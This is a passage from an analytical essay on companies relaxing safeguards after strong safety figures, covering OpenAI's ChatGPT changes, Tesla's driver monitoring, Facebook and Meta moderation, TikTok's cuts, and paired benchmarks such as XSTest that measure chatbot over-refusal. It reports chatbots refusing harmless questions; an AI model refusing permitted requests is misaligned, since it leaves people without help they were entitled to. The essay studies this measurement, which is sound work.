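OpenAI also had commercial reasons to relax restrictions. Some users found GPT-5 colder than its predecessor and felt they had lost a friend. In October, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. Four employees with access to the message said he described "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and told staff that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. An attached memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

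The message is strong evidence of a motive, but weaker evidence that managers thought the safeguards were too strict. The reporters called the model "safer" in their paraphrase. Turley may have been complaining about a stiff tone, which OpenAI could have fixed without changing its rules on suicide or delusions. It is also unclear from the report whether he wrote before or after Altman's post.

Still, OpenAI had evidence that the goal could conflict with users' well-being. In an earlier study with MIT, it had followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely people may use chatbots more, so the study doesn't prove that heavy use caused these outcomes. But it gave the company a reason to examine any change that brought people back more often, and a rise in daily users would not have shown whether they were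 better off.

In the same post, Altman denied that OpenAI was simply trying to increase usage. He wrote that ChatGPT should act like a friend only if the user wanted that, and "not because we are usage-maxxing".

### What OpenAI relaxed, and what it only announced

Altman's post announced several changes at once, and OpenAI carried out only some of them.

| Promise in October 2025 | What followed |
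|---|---|
| More personality and control over tone | OpenAI released the warmer GPT-5.1 and new personality settings in November 2025 |
| Fewer restrictions "in most cases" | A March 2026 model refused fewer harmless questions, but OpenAI credited user feedback |
| Erotica for verified adults | OpenAI postponed it twice and shelved it in March 2026 |

OpenAI fulfilled the first promise soonest. Its *GPT‑5.1* (2025) announced a default model that was "now warmer", and Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025) lists new settings that included "Friendly", "Candid" and "Quirky". These changes affected how ChatGPT talked but did not permit any particular kind of content.

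They may still have had a downside. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) and its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published a month later, give scores on deliberately difficult conversations. The table shows the share of replies that broke OpenAI's policy, which is 100% minus the published score.

| Default model | Failures on mental health | Failures on emotional reliance |
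|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 74.9% | 31.2% |
| GPT-5, October 2025 | 5.6% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5.1 Instant, November 2025 | 11.7% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant, December 2025 | 0.5% | 6.2% |

With GPT-5.1, failures on mental health doubled and failures on emotional reliance almost quadrupled. OpenAI called both regressions slight, which is fair when the scores are compared with August's. Early measurements on real users showed a small improvement on mental health and a decline on emotional reliance, but OpenAI had low confidence in both. By December the mental health score had more than recovered, but the emotional reliance score, which a friendlier chatbot seems most likely to affect, had not. The scores can't establish that warmth was the cause, because OpenAI changed other things in the same release. For example, GPT-5.1 was much better than the October model at resisting attempts to trick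 it.

The tests were also changing. OpenAI reported the August model's emotional reliance score as 0.507 in October and 0.688 in November, though the model was the same. Anyone who compared one model's October score with another's November score would have mistaken a change in the test for a change in safety.

The second promise is harder to trace, because OpenAI published no list of the restrictions it meant to relax. The closest it came was in March 2026, when its *GPT‑5.3 Instant* acknowledged complaints that GPT-5.2 Instant sometimes refused questions it should have been able to answer safely. GPT-5.2 Instant also had the near-perfect mental health score. A manager who suspected it was too cautious would have been partly right, but the evidence came from users it had refused, not from the score.

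GPT-5.3 Instant refused less than GPT-5.2 Instant, but OpenAI reported that it scored worse on self-harm and disallowed sexual content. The company saw no increase in bad replies about self-harm in trials with real users, and said it would investigate why the two results differed. Fewer refusals and lower safety scores suggest a looser threshold for refusing, but without an over-refusal rate for both models, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the drop in refusals came from better judgement about which questions were safe.

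### The adult mode

The safety results Altman relied on hardly covered the boldest part of his post, the plan to allow erotica. OpenAI's October tests checked how ChatGPT replied to people in distress and whether it refused forbidden sexual content, but not what would happen if it had permitted sexual conversations for weeks with someone attached to it. According to Adler, OpenAI banned erotica in 2021 because of that kind of attachment. One customer ran a role-playing game on OpenAI's models in which more than 30% of players' conversations turned explicitly lewd, and OpenAI's staff worried most about how intensely users became involved with chatbots.

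OpenAI set up a council of outside experts on wellbeing hours before Altman's announcement, which he made without warning his staff. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, the council's members unanimously opposed the plan when the company briefed them in January 2026. They argued that erotica from a chatbot could create unhealthy dependence and that minors would find ways to reach it. One warned that OpenAI could end up with a "sexy suicide coach". The company had already told them it intended to go ahead.

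As with romantic role-play at Meta, ChatGPT's adult mode depended on telling adults from children. OpenAI's software estimated a user's age from how the person used ChatGPT, and at one point it misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. With around 100 million users under 18 each week, that error rate would have given about 12 million minors access, although not all of them would have asked for erotica. OpenAI responded that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system would be foolproof, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*.

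The same check could have produced a much more flattering number. If ChatGPT had 700 million adult users and the software recognised 95% of them, it would have admitted 665 million adults along with the 12 million minors. The company could then have truthfully said that more than 98% of the people it admitted were adults. A stricter threshold would have admitted fewer minors, but more adults would have had to prove their age.

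The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) puts the error rate at about 10% of users, which may be a different measurement of the same software. The article also describes how OpenAI struggled to allow sexual content without allowing illegal material. The company had trained its models to avoid sexual content, and when engineers added such material to the training data, the models also produced illegal scenarios that were hard to filter out.

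In December, the month for which Altman had promised erotica, OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 Instant refused fewer requests for sexualised text. ChatGPT had accidentally become looser for a time in the way Altman had announced, but OpenAI treated this as a fault and added safeguards around the model. The company said its testing suggested no effect on content involving minors, although the model's score on the hard test for that category fell slightly, from 0.957 to 0.935, which could be chance.

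OpenAI put the adult mode on hold indefinitely in late March 2026. It wanted to do long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding, AFP reported in *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026). Employees had questioned whether the product fitted the company's mission, and investors thought it risked too much of OpenAI's reputation for what The Next Web quotes as a "relatively small upside". It is unclear which objection was decisive. The advisers' arguments had not been enough in January, so the investors' doubts, the technical trouble or the combination of them all may have mattered more. The feature still had no launch date in September 2026, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

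The OpenAI case therefore offers strong evidence that an executive used a safety gain to argue for loosening restrictions, but much weaker evidence that loosening them caused harm. Nobody has shown that the changes of November 2025 hurt users, and the riskiest change never reached them.

### Texting in a Tesla

Tesla sells a driver-assistance package called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. Despite the name, the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over, and the car monitors whether they are. At Tesla's annual meeting in November 2025, Elon Musk complained that the car was "a little strict about keeping eyes on the road" and said the company almost felt comfortable letting people text and drive. *Elon Musk says Tesla owners will soon be able to text* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports that he expected to allow this in a month or two, during which Tesla would "look closely at the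 safety statistics".

Musk linked the change to the safety record before anyone had reviewed the statistics. When he promised to look at them, he also said that Tesla "will allow you to text and drive essentially". He did not say which statistics would count, or what result would lead Tesla to keep the rule.

On 4 December a user asked him on X whether the latest version, 14.2.1, allowed texting. "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes," he replied. He gave no figures and did not say which traffic conditions he meant. The owner's manual for the Model Y still told drivers not to use handheld devices with Autopilot, Tesla's more basic system. Texting while driving was also illegal almost everywhere in the United States.

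It is difficult to establish what Tesla changed in the car. Teslarati, a site for Tesla enthusiasts, tried to find out when the software would let a driver look at a phone without a nudge from the monitoring system, and advised readers not to text even if Tesla allowed it. An owner had to discover the rule by experiment, which is a poor way to learn a safety system's limits. Musk's words are good evidence that he wanted to relax the monitoring and said Tesla had done so, but not of how much Tesla relaxed it.

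The larger problem is that Tesla's statistics come from cars with a supervising driver. They are good partly because drivers were watching the road, so they don't show that drivers can safely look away. Alexandra Mueller, a researcher at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, told Rogelberg that if drivers text, "all your safety assessments on the technology don't apply anymore". Suppose the software makes a dangerous mistake once every 10,000 miles and an attentive driver catches 99 out of every 100. The car then crashes once every million miles. If a driver who is texting catches only 90 out of 100, the car crashes once every 100,000 miles, ten times as often, with the same software.

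Tesla Oracle's *FSD v14* (2025) reports a better argument from Musk. He said the strict monitoring led some drivers to turn FSD off, text, and turn it back on, which was less safe than texting with it running. If he was right, the safeguard was causing some of the harm it was meant to prevent, and the case for loosening it would not depend on a good safety score.

Whether he was right depends on how many drivers did this. In an example with invented numbers, a driver who watches the road with FSD on has a risk of 1, one who texts with it on has a risk of 2, and one who texts with it off has a risk of 5. If 100 drivers would like to text, and the strict rule makes 20 of them switch FSD off and text while the other 80 pay attention, the total risk is 180. If Tesla lets all 100 text with FSD on, the total is 200, so the strict rule is safer. The looser rule is safer once more than 25 would switch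 off. Tesla could estimate the real risks because it can record when drivers turn the system off, but Musk didn't cite a count of drivers who did so.

A rule that depends on traffic is sensible in principle, because the car would demand attention only when the driver might have to act. But the car would have to predict its own mistakes, and traffic is only a rough guide to those. In October 2025 the US road safety regulator opened an investigation into FSD after complaints that cars had run red lights or swerved into other lanes, including into oncoming traffic. A car that doesn't detect a red light can't alert the driver to it. Musk offered no evidence that version 14.2.1 was better than earlier versions at predicting when the driver would be needed.

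Musk had a strong incentive to make FSD more attractive regardless of the statistics. Tesla's sales had been lagging, and one of the goals in his $1 trillion pay package was 10 million active FSD subscriptions. He called texting the "killer" application because it was what people wanted to do.

### Why Waymo's assertive cars are a different case

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, seems at first to fit the same pattern. Its cars had a reputation for extreme politeness and an excellent safety record, and in 2025 they began to drive more aggressively. *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) describes cars changing lanes in a tunnel and setting off early at a four-way stop. Police in San Bruno, California, pulled one over for an illegal U-turn. A company spokeswoman told Bindley that Waymo's cars had 91% fewer crashes involving serious injury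 than human drivers in 100 million driverless miles.

But the company did not give that record as its reason. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management, said that Waymo had made the cars "confidently assertive" because it could not otherwise expand in a city as busy as San Francisco, where passive cars disrupt traffic. The idea that Waymo was using up surplus safety, much as a team uses up an error budget, comes from a blogger, who wrote in Pixel Envy's *Waymo Data Indicates Dramatic Safety Improvements Over Human Drivers* that the company appeared to treat its record as a "cushion for experimentation". Waymo may have done so privately, but its published statements give only the traffic explanation. It could watch its cars hold up traffic, so it did not have to infer from a low crash rate that they were too timid.

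Ludwick's main example is also closer to better discrimination between cases than to a looser threshold. A driver should not cross a double yellow line, but should not block the road either, so a person stuck behind a parked delivery truck will cross the line to get round it. Waymo's cars now do the same. If they cross only when the way is clear, they have learned to recognise an exception without becoming more careless about the rule. Setting off early at a four-way stop is harder to defend this way, and Ludwick would not comment on particular incidents.

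## Content moderation: quiet periods, error rates and automation

Like Waymo, Meta cited direct evidence of overcaution, in its case wrongful removals, when it loosened its moderation in January 2025. The company, then called Facebook, had less evidence when it broke up its election team and lifted emergency safeguards following what looked like a quiet few weeks after the 2020 US election. TikTok's recent cuts to its moderation staff raise the different question of whether software that removes most rule-breaking videos can replace the people who remove the rest.

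### The end of Facebook's civic integrity team

Civic Integrity was the Facebook team that worked on risks to elections, including misinformation. Frances Haugen, a product manager there, copied tens of thousands of pages of internal research before she left in May 2021. That October, in CBS News' *Whistleblower*, she summarised managers' message to the team as "we made it through the election. There wasn't riots," and said they had concluded that Facebook could now do without the team. In Senate testimony broadcast by CNN (2021), she said she realised that help had to come from outside the company when Facebook dissolved the team.

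A staff note supports part of her account. The Washington Post's *Inside Facebook, Jan. 6 violence fueled anger, regret over missed warning signs* (2021) quotes the note, which Guy Rosen, Facebook's vice president for integrity, sent on 2 December 2020, a month after the vote. Rosen praised his staff's "incredible progress in getting problems under control" and called the election a major milestone. He then outlined a reorganization that divided Civic Integrity's responsibilities among several other teams, and presented the change as a sign of the team's success and maturity.

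Rosen cited a good result in the same message that announced the break-up of the team behind it. His argument was closer to saying that the problem had been solved, and he did not call the team overcautious. No comparable document about Meta's chatbots is public.

Facebook rejects the word "dissolved". "We did not disband Civic Integrity," Rosen told TIME (2021), saying the company had integrated it into a larger team called Central Integrity. Monika Bickert, who ran content policy, gave the same answer in a CNN interview transcribed by Media Matters. *Facebook Splits Up Unit At Center of Contested Election Decisions* (Heath, 2020), published by The Information, puts the number of people affected at roughly 300, while the Post's figure is about 200. Both sides agree that the staff moved to other teams and that the unit ceased to exist, but they disagree about whether its work suffered.

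Another explanation for the break-up is that managers had tired of the team's criticism, as people familiar with internal discussions told the Post. Team members aired their concerns on an internal message board that more than 60,000 employees could read, and many of their posts ended up in unflattering news stories. A former official said the leadership wanted to "decentralize the team and the power they had". If that is right, the quiet election gave managers a convenient occasion for a change they already wanted. These sources were anonymous, and some were former employees, who may have had grievances. Rosen's note isn't neutral evidence either, since a manager announcing an unwelcome reorganisation has good reason to describe it as a success.

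### Emergency measures and the Capitol attack

Facebook had also prepared temporary safeguards for the election, which staff called "break the glass" measures. Rosen (2021), in *Our Comprehensive Approach to Protecting the US 2020 Elections Through Inauguration Day*, wrote that these included limiting the spread of live videos that Facebook's software linked to the election and automatically removing posts at lower confidence than usual. According to Michigan Public's *How the 'Stop the Steal' movement outwitted Facebook* (2021), an NPR report based on Haugen's documents, the company also capped the number of people a group member could invite each day.

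Facebook had a reasonable argument for lifting such measures. In a memo to staff, *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, it compared them to closing all of a town's roads because of a threat in one neighbourhood. It acknowledged that they had affected a lot of harmless content, some of it unrelated to the election. This claim of over-removal is the right kind of evidence that the measures were too cautious, but the memo gives no count of the harmless posts.

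Facebook decided when to lift the safeguards by tracking signs of harm. Officials told the Post that they rolled back some protections in December only after measures of problematic content had "declined markedly". Rosen wrote that Facebook turned some off gradually as warning signals, such as spikes in reported content, returned to earlier levels. But those signals fell while the safeguards were running, so Facebook could not tell from them whether the problem had gone away or the safeguards were still containing it. To find out, it needed a comparison group of users without the safeguards.

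The signals also failed to reflect the main danger. Facebook had prepared for foreign interference and for unrest on election night, and its staff were relieved when neither happened. "It was like we could take a victory lap," a former employee told the Post. Meanwhile, supporters of Donald Trump were organising around the false claim that the election had been stolen. Facebook banned the first "Stop the Steal" group on 5 November, two days after the vote, when it had more than 360,000 members. Others replaced it, and company researchers later found that almost all the fastest-growing groups at that time belonged to the movement.

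According to Michigan Public, the researchers concluded that Facebook's policies were built to catch fake accounts and did little to address "coordinated authentic harm", which is harm caused by real people acting together under their own names. The company had removed individual groups without recognising the movement behind them. Like the DEF CON contest, the election had tested Facebook on the wrong problems to inform the decision that followed.

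By 16 December, Facebook had reversed a change that favoured authoritative news sources over highly partisan ones, according to a New York Times report. *What's worse than an insurrection?*, a list of the company's reversals by the campaign group Accountable Tech, quotes the report. Some employees had asked to keep the "nicer news feed". The Post reports that Facebook began to track a rise in toxic content as 6 January approached. When a crowd of Trump's supporters stormed the US Capitol that day, the company hurried to restore many of the measures it had turned off.

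An Associated Press story in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) cites an internal spreadsheet showing that Facebook rolled back as many as 22 measures "at some point after the election". That phrase leaves unclear how many were off on 6 January. Facebook says many stayed on until the inauguration or into February, and that it kept some permanently, such as no longer recommending political groups.

The groups began growing rapidly in early November, before the December rollbacks. This timing counts against the idea that lifting the safeguards let the movement grow. The groups kept growing even after Facebook cut the daily limit on invitations from 100 to 30, partly because 0.3% of members sent 30% of the invitations. Removing other safeguards may have made the last weeks worse, and staff evidently thought the measures were worth restoring, but no published document includes an estimate of how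 much difference they would have made.

In an often-cited internal report, Facebook admitted that it had failed to deal with "election delegitimizing movements", which is serious, but it did not admit to inciting the Capitol attack itself. Michigan Public describes the report as acknowledging that Facebook "helped incite the Capitol Insurrection". In the longer passage that the Post quotes, those words describe the movements, whose growth Facebook wanted to study.

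Haugen believes Facebook lifted the safeguards to put growth ahead of safety. Investigators for the congressional committee on the attack, writing in Just Security, found that people at social media companies who proposed bold measures met political resistance more often than explicitly financial resistance. Political and financial resistance can be hard to separate, and there was also concern about overcaution. The Post reports that Facebook declined some safeguards after Zuckerberg objected that they would produce too many "false positives" or reduce engagement.

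In 2019 a Facebook data scientist estimated that limiting "deep reshares", posts that reach people through a chain of users they don't know, would cut political misinformation by 25% in links and by half in photos. Some of the integrity team wanted to make the limit permanent. Facebook objected that the limit reduced the reach of harmless and harmful posts equally, so the company used it only in emergencies. That could be the right decision, but it depends on how much harmless material lost its audience and how much users valued that material, and Facebook didn't publish an estimate of either.

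The break-up of the team may have had longer-lasting effects than the December rollbacks. Accountable Tech quotes TIME's conclusion that the break-up made it harder to respond effectively to 6 January. The group also says Facebook cut its core election staff by 80% before the 2022 midterms, from more than 300 people to about 60. That overstates the cut, because the first figure included people from across the company and the second left out those who split their time between elections and other work.

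### Meta's loosening of January 2025

Four years later, Meta gave a different reason for relaxing its safeguards. Shortly before the change, Nick Clegg, its president of global affairs, wrote in a post quoted by Northeastern University that "our error rates are too high" and that Meta too often removed harmless content. On 7 January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg announced the new approach in a video, *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes*. He conceded that Meta would catch less bad material in return for fewer wrongful removals.

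Meta ended its US fact-checking programme and dropped some restrictions on speech about gender and sexual identity. It continued to search for illegal and severe violations but relied more on user reports for milder ones. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) explains that the company then reduced mistakes by switching off automated systems that made too many, giving other classifiers better information, and raising the confidence required before its software removed a post. Better information helps classifiers distinguish violations from permitted posts, while requiring more confidence makes enforcement more lenient.

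Meta cited an estimate that one or two in every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes, excluding its actions against large-scale spam. This is much better evidence of overcaution than a low harm rate, because it measures how often Meta removed harmless posts. It still doesn't settle whether Meta was overcautious, because an error rate of 10–20% means four to nine correct removals for every wrongful one, and the error rate varies widely between subjects.

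Mistakes also tend to cluster among the posts that software is least sure about, so a company can reduce them while keeping most of its correct removals. Suppose Meta removes 1,000 posts and 150 of them are harmless. Among the 200 posts that barely crossed the threshold for removal, 100 are harmless. If Meta raises the threshold enough to leave those 200 up, it avoids two-thirds of its mistakes but also leaves up 100 posts that break the rules. Whether this is a good tradeoff depends on what those 100 posts contain.

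Meta did not cite safety success as its reason for the change, so the change falls outside the pattern. Meta may also have had unstated reasons. An AFP report, The Star's *Watchdog* (2026), notes that many people saw the decision as an attempt to appease the incoming Trump administration, whose supporters had long complained of censorship. Even if Meta had a political motive, it could still be right about its error rate.

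### Mistakes, removals and harm since the change

Meta reported that it had halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States by the end of March 2025, and its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction at more than 75%. The prevalence of most kinds of rule-breaking content stayed roughly the same, though violent and graphic content on Facebook was an exception.

| Period | Mistakes | Prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook | Meta's explanation for the change in prevalence |
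|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 10–20% of removals (December) | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Q1 2025 | Down by half in the US | About 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and work to reduce mistakes |
| Q2 2025 | Down by more than 75% in the US | Higher | Changes made to reduce mistakes |
| Q3 2025 | Under 10% of removals worldwide | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new reviewer training and workflows |
| Q4 2025 | Steady, apart from a brief bug | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to detection software |
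| Q2 2026 | About 9% of removals worldwide | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

(The worldwide figures for mistakes are for Facebook. On Instagram, mistakes fell from under 13% of removals in the third quarter of 2025 to about 8% in mid-2026.)

Measured prevalence in this category roughly tripled in a year and a half. Each report described a modest change with its own explanation, so a reader of only one could easily miss the overall rise. Some of the increase came from relabelling, and wars and disasters also produce violent images. But Meta attributed the increase in the second quarter of 2025 to its efforts to reduce mistakes, and said it had since taken steps to limit that increase. Meta had reason to prefer another explanation, so this is an unusually direct admission that loosening enforcement increased users' exposure to harmful content.

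Meta's 75% reduction in mistakes could mean that its decisions became more accurate or that it made fewer decisions. For example, a company might remove 1,000 posts, 150 of them harmless. If it then removed only 250 posts at the same error rate, its mistakes would also fall by 75%. SMEX, a digital rights group, argues that Meta's improvement came partly from looking for fewer violations.

Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that Facebook took down 3.4 million pieces of hateful content in the first quarter of 2025, the fewest since 2018, and that spam removals fell from 730 million to 366 million. Accuracy may well have improved too. If 10–20% of removals were wrong in December 2024 and about 9% were wrong in mid-2026, the error rate fell somewhat, though by much less than 75%. The comparison is rough because the later figures are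 worldwide averages and Meta may not have treated spam the same way in both sets of figures.

Even so, wrongful removals remained common in absolute terms. The Post Millennial reports that Meta itself counted 36.5 million on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025, or about 570,000 a day in total. Meta left alone or correctly removed more than 99.9% of all posts, but that matters little to a user whose post was wrongly removed.

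### A high detection rate with most of the harm still up

Meta's proactive detection rate also fell after January 2025. This rate is the share of the rule-breaking content Meta acted on that it found before any user reported it. It excludes posts that neither Meta nor its users caught.

The proactive rate leaves out violating content that Facebook never acts on, which can be most of it. One internal study that Haugen disclosed to CBS News estimated that Facebook might act on only 3–5% of hate and about 0.6% of violence and incitement. Suppose users post 100,000 hateful messages, and Facebook acts on 4,000 of them, including 3,800 that it finds before anyone complains. Its proactive rate is 95%, even though 96,000 hateful messages are still up.

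A high rate does not show that Meta is overcautious either, because harmless posts enter the calculation only when Meta mistakes them for violations, and then they can count as successes. In 2025 the rate fell partly because Meta had chosen to wait for reports of milder violations, so it would have been wrong to read the fall as a failure of detection.

### When the rules change, prevalence changes meaning

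In June 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that campaigns against online abuse, published a study of nearly eight million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of Congress. It compared the six months before Meta eased its content moderation with the six months after. According to KSL's *Violent threats against lawmakers surged after Meta eased content moderation, report finds*, abusive comments rose from about 24,000 to 78,000, and violent threats from 1,800 to more than 7,500. A Meta spokesman replied in The Star that the company had not received the report before publication, and that "the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase throughout 2025."

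Both statements can be true. Prevalence is a share of all content views on Facebook, so a few thousand extra threats against 100 politicians are far too few to affect it, however alarming to the people threatened. Meta also cited the wrong category, since its reports list violence and incitement separately from hateful conduct.

Prevalence can also improve just because the rules are looser, as can chatbot scores graded against company policy, since its numerator counts only views of content that breaks the current rules. Suppose five in every 10,000 views are of hateful posts, and new rules permit two of those five. Prevalence falls to three in 10,000, though users see the same posts as before. If views of both the permitted and the banned posts then rise by two-thirds, prevalence returns to five in 10,000. The company can truthfully report no increase from the original figure, although views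 of posts that the old rules banned have risen from five to more than eight in 10,000.

How much of this happened at Meta is unknown. To find out, the company could have reviewers label the same sample of posts under both sets of rules and publish both results. In March 2026, Meta announced that it would start using AI to help measure prevalence in its next reports, which cover the first half of 2026. This change also makes comparisons harder.

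Language models classified the comments in CCDH's study, with an accuracy of about 79% when people checked the results, according to Ynet's *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*. Errors of that size probably can't explain a fourfold rise in threats unless the models wrongly flagged many more comments in the second period. A bigger problem is that Donald Trump took office in the same month that Meta loosened its rules, so people may have sent politicians more and angrier comments whatever Facebook did. The Anti-Defamation League, which opposed Meta's change, reported a nearly fivefold rise in antisemitic harassment of Jewish members of Congress in ADL (2025), but that before-and-after comparison has the same flaw. Comparing comments to the same politicians on a platform that had kept its rules would have been more informative.

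### TikTok's moderator cuts

TikTok's decisions were more about staffing than rules. In August 2025 it told several hundred trust and safety workers in London that their jobs were at risk. It planned to move work to other European offices and outside contractors, and to use more AI. The company described this as part of a reorganisation to concentrate moderation in fewer places. It also said that automated systems took down more than 85% of the videos it removed for breaking its rules. Reuters reported that TikTok had given a similar figure, 80%, when it cut several hundred jobs in October 2024, many of them in Malaysia.

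TikTok cited high automation rates to defend the cuts on efficiency grounds. It argued that software could do the moderators' work and did not accuse them of removing too much. The favorable figures may have led to safety staff losing their jobs without anyone taking those figures as a sign of overcaution.

The Communication Workers Union, which represents some of the London staff, objected that TikTok was replacing experienced people with immature technology and putting users at risk. The announcement came about a week before staff were due to vote on union recognition, which gave the union grounds to suspect a motive other than safety or efficiency.

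TikTok moderators in Berlin went on strike in July 2025 over plans to replace a trust and safety team of about 150. Their union, ver.di, said they had been training the AI that would take over their work, and strikers demanded fair pay for that training. The claim is plausible because companies usually train moderation software on human moderators' past decisions, though this doesn't establish how much of TikTok's system came from the Berlin team. If moderators supply the examples, the software's accuracy depends partly on their continued work, because users keep inventing new slang and new ways round the rules. An automation rate achieved with their help is therefore poor evidence of how the system will perform a year after they leave.

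The automated share can also rise when moderation gets worse. It is the percentage of all removed videos that software removes without a human decision. Suppose TikTok removes 1,000 videos, 850 by software and 150 by moderators. It then dismisses the moderators, and the software catches only 50 of the 150 videos they would have removed. The other 100, which are the difficult cases, stay up and no longer count as removals, so the automated share rises from 85% to 100%.

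### Two platforms with the same good figures

A company can also have excellent figures for prevalence, proactive detection and automation even if it is overcautious. Two hypothetical platforms each have a million posts, including 10,000 that break the rules, and each removes 9,000 of those. Platform A also removes 1,000 harmless posts by mistake, while platform B removes 30,000. For simplicity, all posts that stay up get the same number of views, and removed posts get almost none.

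| Measure | Numerator | Denominator | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Views of rule-breaking posts | All views | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| Proactive detection rate | Rule-breaking posts found before a user report | Rule-breaking posts acted on | 97% | 97% |
| Share removed automatically | Posts removed by software alone | All posts removed | 90% | 90% |
| Precision | Correct removals | All posts removed | 90% | 23% |
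| Over-refusal rate | Harmless posts removed | All harmless posts | 0.1% | 3.0% |

More than three-quarters of platform B's removals are mistakes, but a manager who saw only the first three rows could not tell B from platform A. An even stricter threshold could improve the figures in those rows, because it would catch more rule-breaking posts before users see or report them, and software could make the extra removals.

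## Tests that score harmful and harmless requests together

Platform B's mistakes were visible only in the two rows that counted the harmless posts it removed. A chatbot company can get the same kind of information from a paired evaluation, which reports results on harmful requests and comparable harmless ones together. A manager who suspects overcaution can then check how often the system refuses people it should have helped.

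The harmless requests have to resemble the harmful ones, because any chatbot will answer a cooking question. A test that paired bomb-making requests with requests for recipes would detect almost no wrongful refusals, even in a system that refused every sentence containing the word "bomb".

Suppose managers think a chatbot is too cautious because it lets through only 1% of harmful requests. If it also refuses only 1% of comparable harmless requests, they could gain very little by loosening it. If it refuses 40% of them, the managers are right that there is a problem, but they still have to choose between changing the refusal threshold and making the chatbot better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. In both cases, they and the safety team can discuss a measured refusal rate rather than rely on impressions.

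### From helpfulness scores to matched prompts

In 2022, researchers at Anthropic trained chatbots on people's judgements of both helpfulness and harmlessness. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari, 2026) cites this work as foundational. General helpfulness is a crude test for overcaution, though, because a chatbot can be excellent with essays and spreadsheets and still refuse every question that mentions poison.

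XSTest (Röttger et al., 2024) checks for that weakness with 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) explains that the safe prompts resemble unsafe requests. A pair in this style would be "How do I kill a Python process?" and "How do I kill my neighbour?" A system that reacts to the word "kill" will treat them alike.

XSTest has only 250 safe prompts, so it can't detect small differences. If a model refuses ten of them, its measured over-refusal rate is 4%, but the true rate on prompts of this kind could plausibly be from 2% to 7%. The test has also become too easy, and Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page, which covers 81 models, marks it as saturated. Those models ran without standing instructions. Anthropic found that such instructions can raise the over-refusal rate, so even a perfect score would not show that the finished product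 rarely refuses harmless requests.

A suite that includes a paired test can still give a high average score to a system that refuses everything. The Stanford suite that Kaiyom and colleagues assembled combines one paired test, XSTest, with three tests of harmful requests or attacks. A system that refused everything would handle 200 of XSTest's 450 prompts correctly, or 44%, and score 100% on each of the other three tests, for an average of 86%.

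### Current designs

FORTRESS, a test of risks to national security and public safety, scores harmful replies and needless refusals separately. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), a version adapted to Korea, describes the scoring. For each harmful request, a panel of three AI models answers yes-or-no questions about whether the reply contains particular harmful content, and the more serious questions carry more weight. If four questions have weights of 3, 2, 1 and 1, and the panel answers yes to only the two least serious, the reply's risk score is 2/7, or 29%. The over-refusal score is the share of harmless prompts that the tested model refused.

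An average risk score gives partial credit for partly safe replies, which a plain harmful-response rate does not. But an average of 10% could mean that every reply reveals a little or that one reply in ten reveals everything. A company would need to know which of these is true when deciding whether to loosen its rules.

TwinPrompt also matches harmful prompts with harmless ones. Zong and colleagues used it in an experiment on where refusals come from inside a model. They copied some of the weights (the numbers learned in training) from a model with safety training into a similar model without it. One resulting hybrid refused 27 of 30 prompts from AdvBench, a test with only harmful requests, which on its own would have suggested that the transplant was a clear success. On TwinPrompt, the same hybrid refused 19 of 30 harmful prompts and 11 of 30 harmless ones.

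Those counts are not general refusal rates, because the researchers kept only prompts on which the two original models had disagreed. With a second pair of models, the transplant led to refusals on 21 of 30 harmful prompts and none of five harmless ones. With only five harmless prompts, this apparently much better result is still compatible with an over-refusal rate of up to 45% on prompts of that kind.

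The testing company Artificial Analysis launched the newest of these designs, the Safety Index, on 1 December 2026. According to the company's *Toward a safer future* (2026), the index combines five evaluations. Four are the company's versions of the public tests FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench. The company wrote the fifth to test whether refusals hold up against common tricks. The index compares results on harmful and harmless requests of the same harm type and averages them, giving more weight to refusing harm.

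The company tests closed models through their developers' own services, but runs open-weight models itself without safety filters. Only the closed models' scores can therefore include the effect of filters. This approach is a sensible way to estimate what a determined user could obtain, but it is less useful to a manager who wants to know which safeguard is too strict, unless the results distinguish the model's refusals from the filter's.

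Some new tests still score only harmful requests. Two days after the index, the evaluation company Arena published a safety ranking of 15 open-weight models acting as agents, which can use software tools as well as reply. 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Arena picked 735 dangerous requests out of 180,000 real conversations and gave each model five attempts at each one. Inkling 2 Small did best, complying in 3.6% of attempts, and MiniMax's M3.1 Flash did worst, at 44.2%. Since the requests came from real users, they are probably more realistic than invented ones. But without matching harmless requests, nobody can tell whether Inkling is good at recognising danger or simply refuses a lot.

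### Reading a frontier plot

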